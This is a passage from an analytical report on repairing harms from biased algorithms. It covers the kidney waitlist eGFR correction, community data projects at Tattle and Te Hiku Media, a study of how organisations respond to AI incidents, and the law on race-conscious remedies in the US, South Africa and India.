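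After the initial rise, the transplant rate gradually fell. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund suggests that the gains levelled off because the policy had repaid a historical debt. People who moved up the list got transplants and left it, so some decline among Black candidates would make sense. But the rate fell just as fast for everyone else, so the declines probably had a common cause.

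### Whether anyone else lost out

In a commentary on the study, L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University wrote that the findings suggest that better care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races". The study does not quite establish this, because a change that isn't statistically significant can still be real.

Non-Black candidates outnumbered Black candidates by about 2.2 to 1. If every extra kidney for a Black candidate had come from a non-Black candidate, the rate for non-Black candidates would have fallen by 5.3 / 2.2, or about 2.4 per 1,000. The lower limit of the confidence interval is −1.8, so a complete transfer is unlikely. But a fall of 1.8 would mean that about three quarters of the gain came from non-Black candidates, and the best estimate, −0.6, would mean about a quarter.

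The supply of kidneys grew in these years, which softened the effect. In Li's figures, total transplants rose from 49,296 to 54,621, and white patients received 845 more than before, even though their share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%. Still, moving one patient up the queue moves others down, so some people must have waited longer than they would have without the correction.

This isn't a good objection to the policy. Those people were ahead partly because a formula held others back, so their position was much like that of Harry, who innocently received a stolen bicycle. The objection does mean that supporters should defend the policy by arguing that the place in the queue belonged to someone else, instead of promising that nobody will lose.

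Some of those who moved down were Black. A Black patient whose old test results had disappeared got no credit and fell behind patients whose hospitals had kept better records. The average gain for Black candidates could hide these losses.

### Patients without records

Obayemi and colleagues studied the largest transplant program in Illinois, at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where 274 Black patients were potentially eligible for the correction. Only 109 gained waiting time, while 104 did not because staff could find no qualifying laboratory result. Of the rest, 26 had left the list, 26 had already received a transplant and 9 had died.

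Staff searched the hospital's electronic records by hand. But people with kidney disease also have blood tests in emergency departments, family doctors' offices and commercial laboratories, and no central archive holds the results. Patients who gained waiting time were more likely to have a usable result from when they joined the list. For patients who gained none, staff more often had only blood tests from dialysis, and by then a patient's eGFR has usually been below 20 for a while.

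The rule about crossing 20 made this worse. The patient whose result went from 14 to 11 probably passed through the low twenties some years earlier, and the multiplier may well have delayed her then. If no test survives from that period, the rule treats her as someone the formula never harmed, even though nobody knows whether it did.

Nationally, about a third of Black candidates received credit. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado puts the share at 32% of listings in the policy's first year, according to *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). The totals from Khazanchi and colleagues, 21,119 out of 56,344, come to 37%. Some of the remaining candidates missed out because of bad record-keeping, while others had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed and they needed emergency dialysis. The multiplier may have made no difference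 for this second group. Nobody knows how many people are in each group.

Schold also found that the share varied between transplant centres, perhaps because some were better at tracking down test results. He points out that patients with better access to health care would have had more tests, and so more evidence. If so, the remedy worked best for people who had faced the fewest other obstacles.

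Obayemi and colleagues propose staff to help patients request old results, and a requirement that centres document their searches for those results. OPTN could also have given a modest standard credit to people with no usable records. That would have credited some patients whom the formula never delayed, but giving no credit to anyone without records was also inaccurate.

The policy did nothing for people who never reached the list. Doctors often refer patients for a transplant when their eGFR drops below 20, so the multiplier could delay both the referral and the start of waiting time. Someone who died in 2015 before her doctor referred her had no start date to change, and her family received nothing. Patients who got a kidney in 2022 after extra years on dialysis also received nothing. People who join the list now can still benefit, because programs must keep checking new candidates for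 old eGFR results.

### How far the example reaches

Khazanchi says that the study shows reparative approaches can help with "the harms caused by race-based clinical algorithms". The evidence supports this claim, but it gives much less support to the broader proposal from Davis, Williams and Yang that algorithms should redress structural injustice.

Several things made the kidney case unusually easy to correct. The wrong came from a known multiplier, so staff could work out what a patient's result would have been by dividing by 1.159. OPTN controlled the waiting list, so it could give patients back the waiting time they had lost. Each patient's claim was also limited, because correcting her start date satisfied it in full. By contrast, Darnell, the loan applicant, has no payslip that shows what he would have earned without discrimination, and a bank has no known multiplier with which to calculate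 his missing $3,000.

The case also doesn't test the main disagreement between those who favour equal treatment and those who favour repair. Someone who favours equal treatment should object to a formula that gave different results to two patients with identical blood tests, and could accept backdating as the way to apply one rule to everybody. The policy selected patients by race, but only because the formula had already treated them differently by race. Black Americans are still more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure. Reducing that gap would require the kind of structural change the two sides disagree about.

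Boulware wants similar corrections for other medical tests that wrongly adjust for race. The National Football League has already agreed to one in its concussion settlement, which pays retired players who develop dementia. Doctors compared players' scores on memory and reasoning tests with norms for similar people, and they often used norms that assumed Black men started from a lower level. A Black player therefore had to score worse than a white player to count as impaired. Two Black former players sued in 2020, and in 2022 a federal judge approved an agreement to remove race from the norms and rescore old tests.

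Rescoring was simpler than the kidney correction because the original scores were already in the players' claim files, so nobody had to search for a ten-year-old blood test. The settlement also had no overall cap, so paying one player did not push another down a queue. But rescoring also depended on records, so a player who had never taken the tests had no score to correct.

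## Case studies of community data projects and records of AI incidents

The kidney correction gave patients back their waiting time, but OPTN kept control of the waiting list. Decolonial writers also want affected people to decide how a system works, and a few projects have tried to arrange this. In India, the organisation Tattle builds datasets with people who have faced or fought online abuse. In New Zealand, a Māori radio station has built its own speech recognition. We know about these projects from case studies, which can show how people reached a decision and what they cared about. Case studies are a poor guide to what such projects usually achieve, because people seldom write papers about projects that collapse in their first year.

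### Tattle's datasets on online abuse

Software that filters abuse from social media needs examples of abusive language, and very few exist for Indian languages. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* follows Tattle's work on two datasets in 2024. One lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The other was to contain 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes, for testing whether language models respond safely. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds such tests, paid for the second dataset.

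Tattle invited its contributors personally. For the slur list, it worked with four feminist media organisations. Eight to ten people met online for an hour each week. For the prompts, it brought together 23 people who used Hindi every day, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. All 23 had faced abuse or worked closely with victims.

These people also changed the categories. They pointed out that some slurs against women demean sex work as a profession, and suggested a new label for this. They argued that the test should cover "sexual violence" instead of "sex-related crimes", which could add abuse that is legal.

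Because writing abusive text can be distressing, Tattle held the prompt workshops at most once a week, for 90 minutes, and closed the shared documents between sessions. It also arranged counselling. People who disliked working in the documents could talk instead, and others turned the discussion into prompts.

Tattle paid 1,200 rupees an hour (about $13.50), roughly ten times the usual rate for this work in India. Fewer people took part than it had budgeted for, so it used the leftover money to pay participants an extra 932 rupees per workshop. Someone who attended all six workshops earned 16,392 rupees (about $185). One past contributor, a writer and policy consultant, still turned the project down because of the pay. Tattle also learned that its bid had looked expensive, and it thought funders were unlikely to pay for a larger dataset on the same terms.

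Tattle gave contributors less control over what happened to the datasets afterwards. It had to decide whether social media companies could use the slur list, whether they should pay for it, and whether contributors should get a share. Most contributors told the researchers that Tattle should decide. Some of the journalists had faced physical violence and did not see online abuse as their most pressing problem. Contributors who had an opinion mostly wanted the companies to have the data, even for free, if it would protect anyone. One contributor disagreed and argued for more independence and control over the licence. Tattle valued her criticism but had not found a way to make such decisions collectively.

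People who are offered control of a dataset may not want it, at least on these terms. Tattle paid its contributors to attend workshops, but governing a dataset could take years of work.

The researchers think the datasets may prevent some future harm, but they don't think including people in a dataset makes amends for past harm. They think the lack of accountability needs repair, and that affected people need to be able to hold the platforms to shared standards. Tattle cannot bring this about. It paid the contributors fairly for new work, but the companies that neglected the abuse gave them nothing.

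The study is good evidence that a small project can pay and support people this well, but weaker evidence about the result, because it doesn't test whether filters built with the slur list catch more abuse. Its lead author helped Tattle write the prompts' definitions and develop its principles on pay and governance, so the study is partly an insider's account.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

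Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, owned by five local Māori tribes, or iwi. Its speech recognition software transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language. Large companies build such tools from enormous collections of recorded speech, which te reo Māori lacks. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, attribute this shortage partly to more than 150 years of attempts to assimilate Māori and remove their language. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, upheld a claim that the language was a taonga, or treasure. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, places Te Hiku's work in the history of that claim.

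The radio station Te Hiku Media has kept recordings since 1990, many of them interviews with elders who grew up speaking te reo Māori. The station's history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes a 2013 meeting where elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that started its move into digital technology. Staff later digitised thousands of hours of tape but found that transcribing them by hand took too long. In 2018 they won a government grant to teach computers the language, and they collected more speech through an app. Contributors included a local radio announcer, according to Collins's *Te Hiku Media project teaching machines to speak te reo Maori* (2018). Dragonfly's *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019) reports a much larger state grant that year, of NZ$13 million, for Papa Reo, a platform meant to serve other small languages too.

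The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In May 2024, Leoni and colleagues reported that Te Hiku's rate had fallen from 27% to 10%. RNZ's *Te reo Māori needs to go digital to survive* gives an accuracy of 92%, which is broadly consistent. Te Hiku itself compiled the test recordings used for the 10% figure, so the system may do worse on other speech. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a trial on material from the university's sound archive.

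The lower error rate is weak evidence for community control because, over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and Te Hiku switched to a newer type of model. A company with the same recordings might have made as much progress.

Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions of the model handled this pronunciation well. Engineers then trained a new version because the model lost text when a second person started speaking. The new version, which became the subject of a dispute, had a lower error rate but sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which makes no sense.

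Te Hiku's language specialists did not accept the new model, so the team held it back. The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English recordings added to the training data, since English speakers' "h" sounds are normally spelled with a plain "h". Adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between languages fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. The specialists had also noticed the model confusing two small words, *ko* and *kua*, but accepted this because either one was grammatical.

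A team that looked only at the average error rate would have released the faulty version. Te Hiku belongs to the people who speak the dialect. A commercial developer could hire dialect specialists too, but it might not let them stop a release over a dialect that few of its customers speak.

### Who controls the recordings

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. Te Hiku's history connects this principle with Article 31 of the UN declaration on Indigenous rights, which covers control of cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. The declaration supports these rights but creates no direct way to enforce them (Te Kotahi Research Institute, 2024), so Te Hiku relies largely on its own licence.

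Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, outsiders may use its language tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings it holds, not their owner, and does not release them openly. People who upload recordings to its transcription website remain the guardians of those recordings. Te Hiku forbids anyone to use the website to build Māori datasets or language models.

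Its stated reason is that open release mostly helps those who already have money and engineers, while colonisation has left most Māori without either. Others have adopted similar terms. When New Zealand's public broadcaster agreed to share old recordings with Te Hiku, it ruled out financial gain and any use beyond what they had agreed, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). A government laboratory uses Te Hiku's licence by default for cultural material, as Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* explains.

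The best-known statement of these ideas is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance meant them to complement the FAIR principles for scientific data, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The FAIR principles don't cover who benefits from the data.

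At Te Hiku, collective benefit means any gains from the data go back to the communities the data came from. The specialists who held back the faulty model were exercising authority to control. Responsibility includes building a community's own skills, and nine of the eleven people on the data science project are Indigenous. Under the ethics principle, staff can remove offensive material before training and withhold knowledge that isn't meant for everyone. Tattle's contributors are not an Indigenous people, but the same principles show how the projects differ. Tattle took great care over people's welfare but had not worked out who held authority over the data.

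Te Hiku's licence also has drawbacks. A Māori programmer in Auckland who wanted to build a rival model from its recordings would need permission, and somebody would have to judge whether her purpose fits Māori values. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) warns developers that members of a community rarely all agree. Of the members of the five tribes, 84% live outside the far north, and they may not want the same things as the elders who met in 2013. Trustees represent the tribes, but neither of Te Hiku's papers describes a disagreement among them or how they would settle one.

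According to the Northern Advocate, the tools' users outside the station in 2024 included the public broadcaster, which wanted better transcripts, and the national qualifications authority, which used them for language exams. Te Hiku still depends heavily on government funding. Papa Reo's seven-year funding began in 2020 and is due to end around 2027. MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika* describes another government-funded project, which would apply the transcription tool to climate planning.

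In March 2026 Peter-Lucas Jones, chief executive of the station that gathers the recordings, criticised the loss of a shared national news service at a time when stations also faced proposed cuts of up to 30% (Waatea News' *Māori media leader warns of serious fallout from radio news cuts* (2026)). Te Ao Māori News' *Pressure mounts over proposed Māori media funding cuts as government defends position* (2026) reported a warning that cuts on this scale would close some tribal stations. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reports that the government's budget then provided NZ$48 million for Māori media. Even so, Te Māngai Pāho, which funds Māori broadcasting, expected less money in 2026/27 than the year before.

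A community can accept outside funding without giving up control. A Māori-led voice project at the University of Waikato took funding from Google that came without restrictions, according to Eley (2026), in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’*. But a community that can't pay its own engineers depends on its funders continuing to offer such terms.

### Whether control repairs a wrong

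Much of the case for Te Hiku's control is about good governance and would hold even if nobody had ever suppressed the language. If a fishing village's dialect were dying out because young people had moved to the city, the villagers would have the same reasons to want local speakers to check a model before its release, and to object if a company took recordings of their grandparents without asking.

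Māori also have a historical claim against the Crown. The Crown still exists, a tribunal has upheld the claim, and money for the language goes towards what past governments damaged. This is much closer to repair than anything in Tattle's case. But the NZ$13 million came from a science fund whose other grants all went to university-led projects, so the state was paying for research, regardless of what it owed Māori.

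Public money for Māori radio can more plausibly be called repair, because the stations grew partly out of the 1986 report and later litigation. The distinction matters when budgets are tight, because a government may cut an ordinary programme when its priorities change but can't cancel a debt for that reason. If New Zealand treated this funding as repair, it would have to say how much it owed and what would settle the debt.

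Returning control to people can be a form of repair when it was taken from them. Officials once made decisions about the Māori language that were for Māori to make, and a station that lets Māori make such decisions again restores part of what they lost. In the case of Tattle's contributors, the platforms ignored the abuse but never took a dataset from them, so a say over the dataset would not make up for the neglect. Effective moderation would come closer, especially if the companies also admitted their failure.

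### What organisations do after an AI system causes harm

Tattle and Te Hiku are unusual organisations. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader picture. It covers 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository in which volunteers record controversies involving AI and algorithms. The sample was every complete entry submitted before December 2024.

Three researchers read the summaries and picked out 671 incidents that had led to a tangible action, such as a refund or a redesign, rather than only a statement. They developed categories of action from a random sample of 200 of these. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then searched all 1,060 incidents for each kind of action. In a check on 200 incidents, its labels matched those of human coders 87% of the time for what was done and 79% for who did it.

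Xiao and colleagues group the actions under four goals. An incident can appear in several rows.

| Goal (share of incidents) | Action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment (54%) | Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| | Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| | Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Remedy (15%) | Fines, charges or dismissals | 114 | 11% |
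| | Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Reform (28%) | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11% |
| | Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| | Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| | Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

The names of the goals make the record look better than it is. "Acknowledgment" includes denials, such as Tesla's publication of vehicle logs suggesting that the driver was to blame for a crash. "Remedy" includes fines, which normally go to the state. When Sweden's privacy regulator fined the police for using facial recognition without proper authorisation, the people in the photographs got nothing from the fine. The paper describes removals as a remedy in one place and lists them under reform in another. The 28% for reform must include removals, since the other three actions add up to 22% at most, so a company that took down one harmful picture could count as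 having reformed.

Of these actions, only compensation clearly counts as repair, and the amounts varied widely. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay one entrepreneur €3,800 for damage its search suggestions did to his reputation, while two background-check companies provided $10.5 million in relief to people harmed by inaccurate reports.

The people harmed had little influence over what happened next. Xiao and colleagues found almost no sign that anyone had consulted the people harmed about a remedy or a redesign. By their counts, affected users took legal action in 84 incidents and affected non-users in 27, compared with 44 for advocacy groups and 23 for regulators, although they write that regulators and advocacy groups sued more often. Regulators were far more likely to get a result. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook over Cambridge Analytica ended in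 a $5 billion fine.

The 6% figure for compensation is uncertain. The repository relies mainly on news reports, and journalists prefer dramatic cases involving well-known companies. Such companies are under more pressure to respond, so victims of unreported incidents may get compensation even less often. But reporters also miss private settlements and quiet refunds, and many of the lawsuits were unresolved when the study ended. Coding errors also matter more for rare actions. If the language model wrongly recorded compensation in just 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 cases would be mistakes, though it may also have missed real ones.

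Even if the true figure were twice as high, most of these incidents would have ended without payment to the people harmed. Yet they should be among the easiest wrongs to repair, because the harm is recent, the victims are often still alive, and a company can usually be held responsible. Organisations that seldom compensate people in these circumstances are unlikely to volunteer repair for harm done to those people's grandparents.

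## Legal rulings on remedies that take account of race or group

The law may forbid an organisation from repairing a past wrong by favouring the group that was harmed. In the United States, a bank that lowers its cut-off for loans to Black applicants probably breaks the same law that protects them from discrimination. South Africa and India explicitly allow measures that favour groups who suffered discrimination, and EU law allows them within narrow limits.

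### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that applies to everyone but disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

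Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 and approves everyone with at least 70. Of 1,000 Black applicants, 300 pass, compared with 600 of 1,000 white applicants, mostly because past discrimination left Black families with lower incomes and savings. The model doesn't use race, so there is no disparate treatment. Rejected applicants could claim disparate impact, but the bank would answer that the score predicts repayment. The applicants would then have to show that another model could predict repayment about as well with a smaller gap in approval rates. That is hard when the records are accurate, as they are in cases of historical bias.

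If the bank lowers the cut-off to 60 for Black applicants, 600 of them might pass and the gap would close. But this is disparate treatment, whatever the bank's motives, because a white applicant who scored 65 would be refused a loan that a Black applicant with the same score would get.

Governments also have to satisfy the Constitution. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use race no more than that reason requires. The limits on private companies come mostly from statutes, such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for employers and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lenders.

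### When an algorithm might count as permitted affirmative action

Ho and Xiang (2020) argue in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts would treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150. On the same day, it allowed the university's law school to consider race as part of a looser, "holistic" judgement. Lowering a cut-off from 70 to 60 for one group has the same effect as giving its members ten extra points, so it looks much more like the system the Court rejected than the one it allowed.

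Greater predictive accuracy is not a safe defence for using race either. In 1976, the Court struck down a higher minimum drinking age for men, even though the state showed that police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women.

Ho and Xiang see more hope in cases about government contracts. Cities and federal agencies have reserved contracts for minority-owned firms or let those firms win with slightly higher bids. Courts have sometimes accepted this where the government had a "strong basis in evidence" of its own part in discrimination and the remedy matched that evidence. This standard is hard to meet. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), half of Richmond's population was Black, but minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of the city's prime construction contracts. The Supreme Court said the city should have compared that figure with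 the share of qualified firms that were minority-owned, not with the population.

In lending, Ho and Xiang's approach would put a number on the correction a lender could make. Suppose a state housing agency finds that Black applicants score 20 points lower on average, and that its own past refusals account for 5 of those points. It could correct for those 5 points but not for the other 15, which might come from discrimination by employers and private banks. The agency might argue that it took part passively in that discrimination by putting public money into a discriminatory market, a possibility the Court left open in *Croson*. Ho and Xiang admit that their approach would leave many disparities in place because nobody can trace them to the organisation using the algorithm.

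Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from "race-norming", which means adjusting scores on employment tests by race or using different cut-offs. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a fire department whose written exam predicts success well for white candidates, while its field test predicts it better for other candidates. Even then, the department may not weight the two tests differently by race.

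It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that screens job applications without setting a test. Bent thinks voluntary algorithmic affirmative action should survive both the ban and a general claim of disparate treatment, and that some government versions should survive strict scrutiny. Under the existing cases, an employer's plan must respond to a clear imbalance in its workforce, be temporary and not "unnecessarily trammel" other people's rights. The last condition addresses the objection that innocent people should not bear the burden of remedying past wrongs.

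*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) makes remedies that take account of race harder to defend. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment. But the firefighters had spent months preparing for that exam. Loan applicants don't study for a particular version of a credit model, so they lose much less if a bank replaces its model before they apply.

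### What the 2023 admissions ruling left open

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. He also reasoned that an advantage for some applicants counted against others because places were limited, and that the programs had no logical end point, or what this report calls a stopping rule.

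The ruling removed most of what remained of the holistic approach, which Ho and Xiang had already thought unsuitable for algorithms, but preserved a narrow version of the remedial approach. Roberts said that earlier cases allowed governments to use race to remedy specific, identified instances of past discrimination that had violated the Constitution or a statute, but not to remedy general societal discrimination. Justice Lewis Powell had made the same distinction in 1978, when he called societal discrimination "an amorphous concept of injury that may be ageless".

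The requirement of an earlier violation weakens one of Ho and Xiang's examples. They suggest that Michigan might have justified its 20 points by showing that preferences for the children of alumni put minority applicants at a disadvantage of the same size. Such preferences are not in themselves illegal, so evidence of their effect would probably no longer be enough. The same requirement would also exclude the many colonial wrongs that were lawful at the time.

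It would also exclude most of what Davis, Williams and Yang mean by algorithmic reparation, since they deliberately don't require anyone to be identified as the wrongdoer. The kidney correction fits the ruling much better, because a known formula had delayed particular patients. But defenders of the correction would still need to show that using the formula was unlawful, or argue that restoring lost time gave nobody a racial preference.

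Lower courts have since applied the remedial exception strictly. In July 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, partly because the government had not tied the presumption to specific discrimination. A Texas judge ruled against a similar presumption at the Minority Business Development Agency in 2024. These were contracting and business-aid programs, the area in which Ho and Xiang had seen the most legal scope for remedies that take account of race.

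A remedy that avoids racial categories, such as paying the heirs to the farms that the county seized, is legally safer. The housing agency could likewise contact the people it had wrongly refused, without classifying today's applicants by race. American law therefore most readily allows remedies for victims identified in records, and least readily allows general adjustments to a group's scores.

### Changes that may not be discrimination at all

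Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that Ho, Xiang and Bent concede too much by starting with affirmative action. A developer must know people's race to find out whether a model is biased, but can act on that knowledge without giving anyone preference. For instance, an employer might discover that supervisors gave Black employees worse ratings than equally productive colleagues. If the employer removed those ratings from the training data, white applicants might lose an advantage, but they had no right to be judged by biased ratings.

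Kim also disputes that there is a single correct model from which the fairer one departs. Developers choose the data, the outcome to predict and the method, and equally accurate models may produce different decisions about the same person. In one study Kim cites, removing one person from the training data could change the decision about another. A white applicant who is denied a loan may therefore be unable to show that the developer's attention to race caused the denial.

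Applied to the bank's model, these distinctions come out roughly as follows:

| Change | Where race comes in | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records that wrongly show Black borrowers paying late | Checking the data | Lawful |
| Predict serious default instead of any late payment | Choosing what to predict | Lawful |
| Drop postcodes because they reflect segregation | Choosing the variables | Probably lawful |
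| Remove variables automatically until approval rates match | Training | Uncertain |
| Weigh income differently for each race | Each decision | Barred in credit scoring |
| Set separate cut-offs to equalise approval rates | Each decision | Probably unlawful |

Kim would defend some models that use race in individual decisions, for example where unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. Lenders cannot rely on that argument, because federal rules allow a statistical credit score to use age, within limits, but no other protected characteristic.

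The 2023 ruling concerned universities that considered individual applicants' race, so it did not directly reject Kim's distinction. In February 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school's admissions rules. The school had changed them partly to attract a more diverse class, but officials could not see applicants' race. Declining a case sets no precedent, however, and Roberts had warned universities not to do indirectly what they could not do directly. *Affirmative Action After SFFA* (Feingold, 2024) describes "considerable confusion" about what universities may still do. No court had ruled on race-aware model building when Kim wrote, and none of the later cases described here did so.

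Kim's argument is persuasive for correcting faulty data and badly chosen goals. It is weaker support for repair, because the changes it protects most securely are those that make a process fairer for everybody. Developers who give a group extra points because its members were wronged are doing what Kim meant to distinguish from bias correction.

### The American rules in December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 April 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), he told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and to review pending cases and court settlements that relied on it. He also told the attorney general to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money. The Justice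 Department repealed its own Title VI disparate-impact regulations in December 2025.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers it too, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims against employers and mortgage lenders. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers, says this is true even though the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation. Some states allow similar claims over car loans and credit cards. But the president also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides those state rules, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

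For lenders, the biggest change came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977, the regulation had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this test, effective 21 July 2026. The bank in the example now faces less legal pressure to look for a model with a smaller gap, and it is still not allowed to use race to close the gap.

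The same rule changed special purpose credit programs, which had been the main exception. Before July, a bank could limit a program to Black borrowers if people in that group probably would not get the credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use age, religion, marital status or public assistance income, but only if they have evidence for each borrower that the characteristic would otherwise have prevented the loan. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that in June the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to set up a program, calling it outdated.

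The Bureau reasons that refusing credit because of race is already illegal, and says it found no credit market where people could get no credit because of their race. If someone is turned down for another reason, such as low income, a program can address that reason without mentioning race. This is a reasonable argument about equity, but it doesn't answer the case for repair, because a program based on income would ignore why Darnell earns only $47,000. The argument also leaves out borrowers who can get a loan but pay more for it, whom the old rule covered.

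The ban does not cover nonprofit programs or programs that a federal, state or local law expressly authorises, which keep their exemption under the credit statute. Washington State's help for families affected by racial covenants is expressly authorised by law, but a state that selects people by race must also pass strict scrutiny. The state's preliminary study of how covenants had harmed people would be important evidence under that test. The lawsuit over Evanston's housing grants raises the same constitutional question.

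Banks may also offer programs in particular neighbourhoods or for people on particular incomes, if applicants of every race can use them. But a lender discriminates if it uses a neutral criterion as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race. A bank that chose formerly redlined streets because lenders had deprived them of credit would have a better defence than one that chose them because most residents were Black. The two banks might choose the same streets, so a court would have to look at their managers' written reasons. Neither bank could use So and D'Ignazio's finding that race-conscious programs would narrow the housing wealth gap faster in its defence, because the rule forbids lenders to aim for a racial result.

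Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer reports. The rule remains in force. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the judges could restore the effects test. But Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau.

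However the courts rule, many lenders will lack the data on race needed to study the problem. For loans other than mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, except for purposes such as testing their own compliance.

### South Africa and India

South Africa's constitution defines equality to include measures that protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. Under this substantive view of equality, remedial measures are part of equality, not exceptions that need special justification. In *Minister of Finance v Van Heerden* (2004), the state had paid larger pension contributions for members of parliament who first took office in 1994 than for many who had served under apartheid. The Constitutional Court upheld the scheme. It asked whether the measure was aimed at people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, was designed to help them, and promoted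 equality. The government did not have to prove that every beneficiary had suffered such discrimination.

South African law has also put a remedial preference directly into a score. Under a procurement act passed in 2000, public bodies judged most ordinary tenders out of 100 points, with 80 for price and up to 20 for goals that could include contracting with people disadvantaged by past racial discrimination. The price points were

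80 × (1 − (P − Pmin)/Pmin)

where P is a firm's price and Pmin is the lowest acceptable bid. Suppose one firm bids 1 million rand and has no preference points, so it scores 80. A second bids 1.2 million, which earns 64 points for price, and has all 20 preference points. It wins with 84. At 1.25 million the two would tie, so the preference is worth at most a quarter of the lowest price.

This shows that a legislature can put an exact, public figure on a remedial preference. But the 20 points aren't an estimate of what anyone lost, and the formula has no provision for ending the preference. Parliament passed a replacement law in 2024.

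South African courts limit how race-based remedies are designed. In 2016, the Constitutional Court ruled against the prisons department because its staffing targets followed the national population and ignored regional differences. The targets had disadvantaged applicants classified as Coloured, an official category for people of mixed ancestry, who make up a far larger share of the population in the Western Cape than nationally. A developer who set group targets for an algorithm would also have to choose between national and regional populations. The courts have often ruled on tenders and staffing plans, but none of these rulings involved a machine-learning model.

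India relies more on reserved places. Its constitution allows the state to reserve university places and public jobs for Scheduled Castes (which include the groups once treated as "untouchable"), Scheduled Tribes and other "backward classes". In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld the reservation of 27% of central government jobs for these other backward classes, but excluded their better-off members, the "creamy layer". It also said that reservations should not normally exceed 50% in total.

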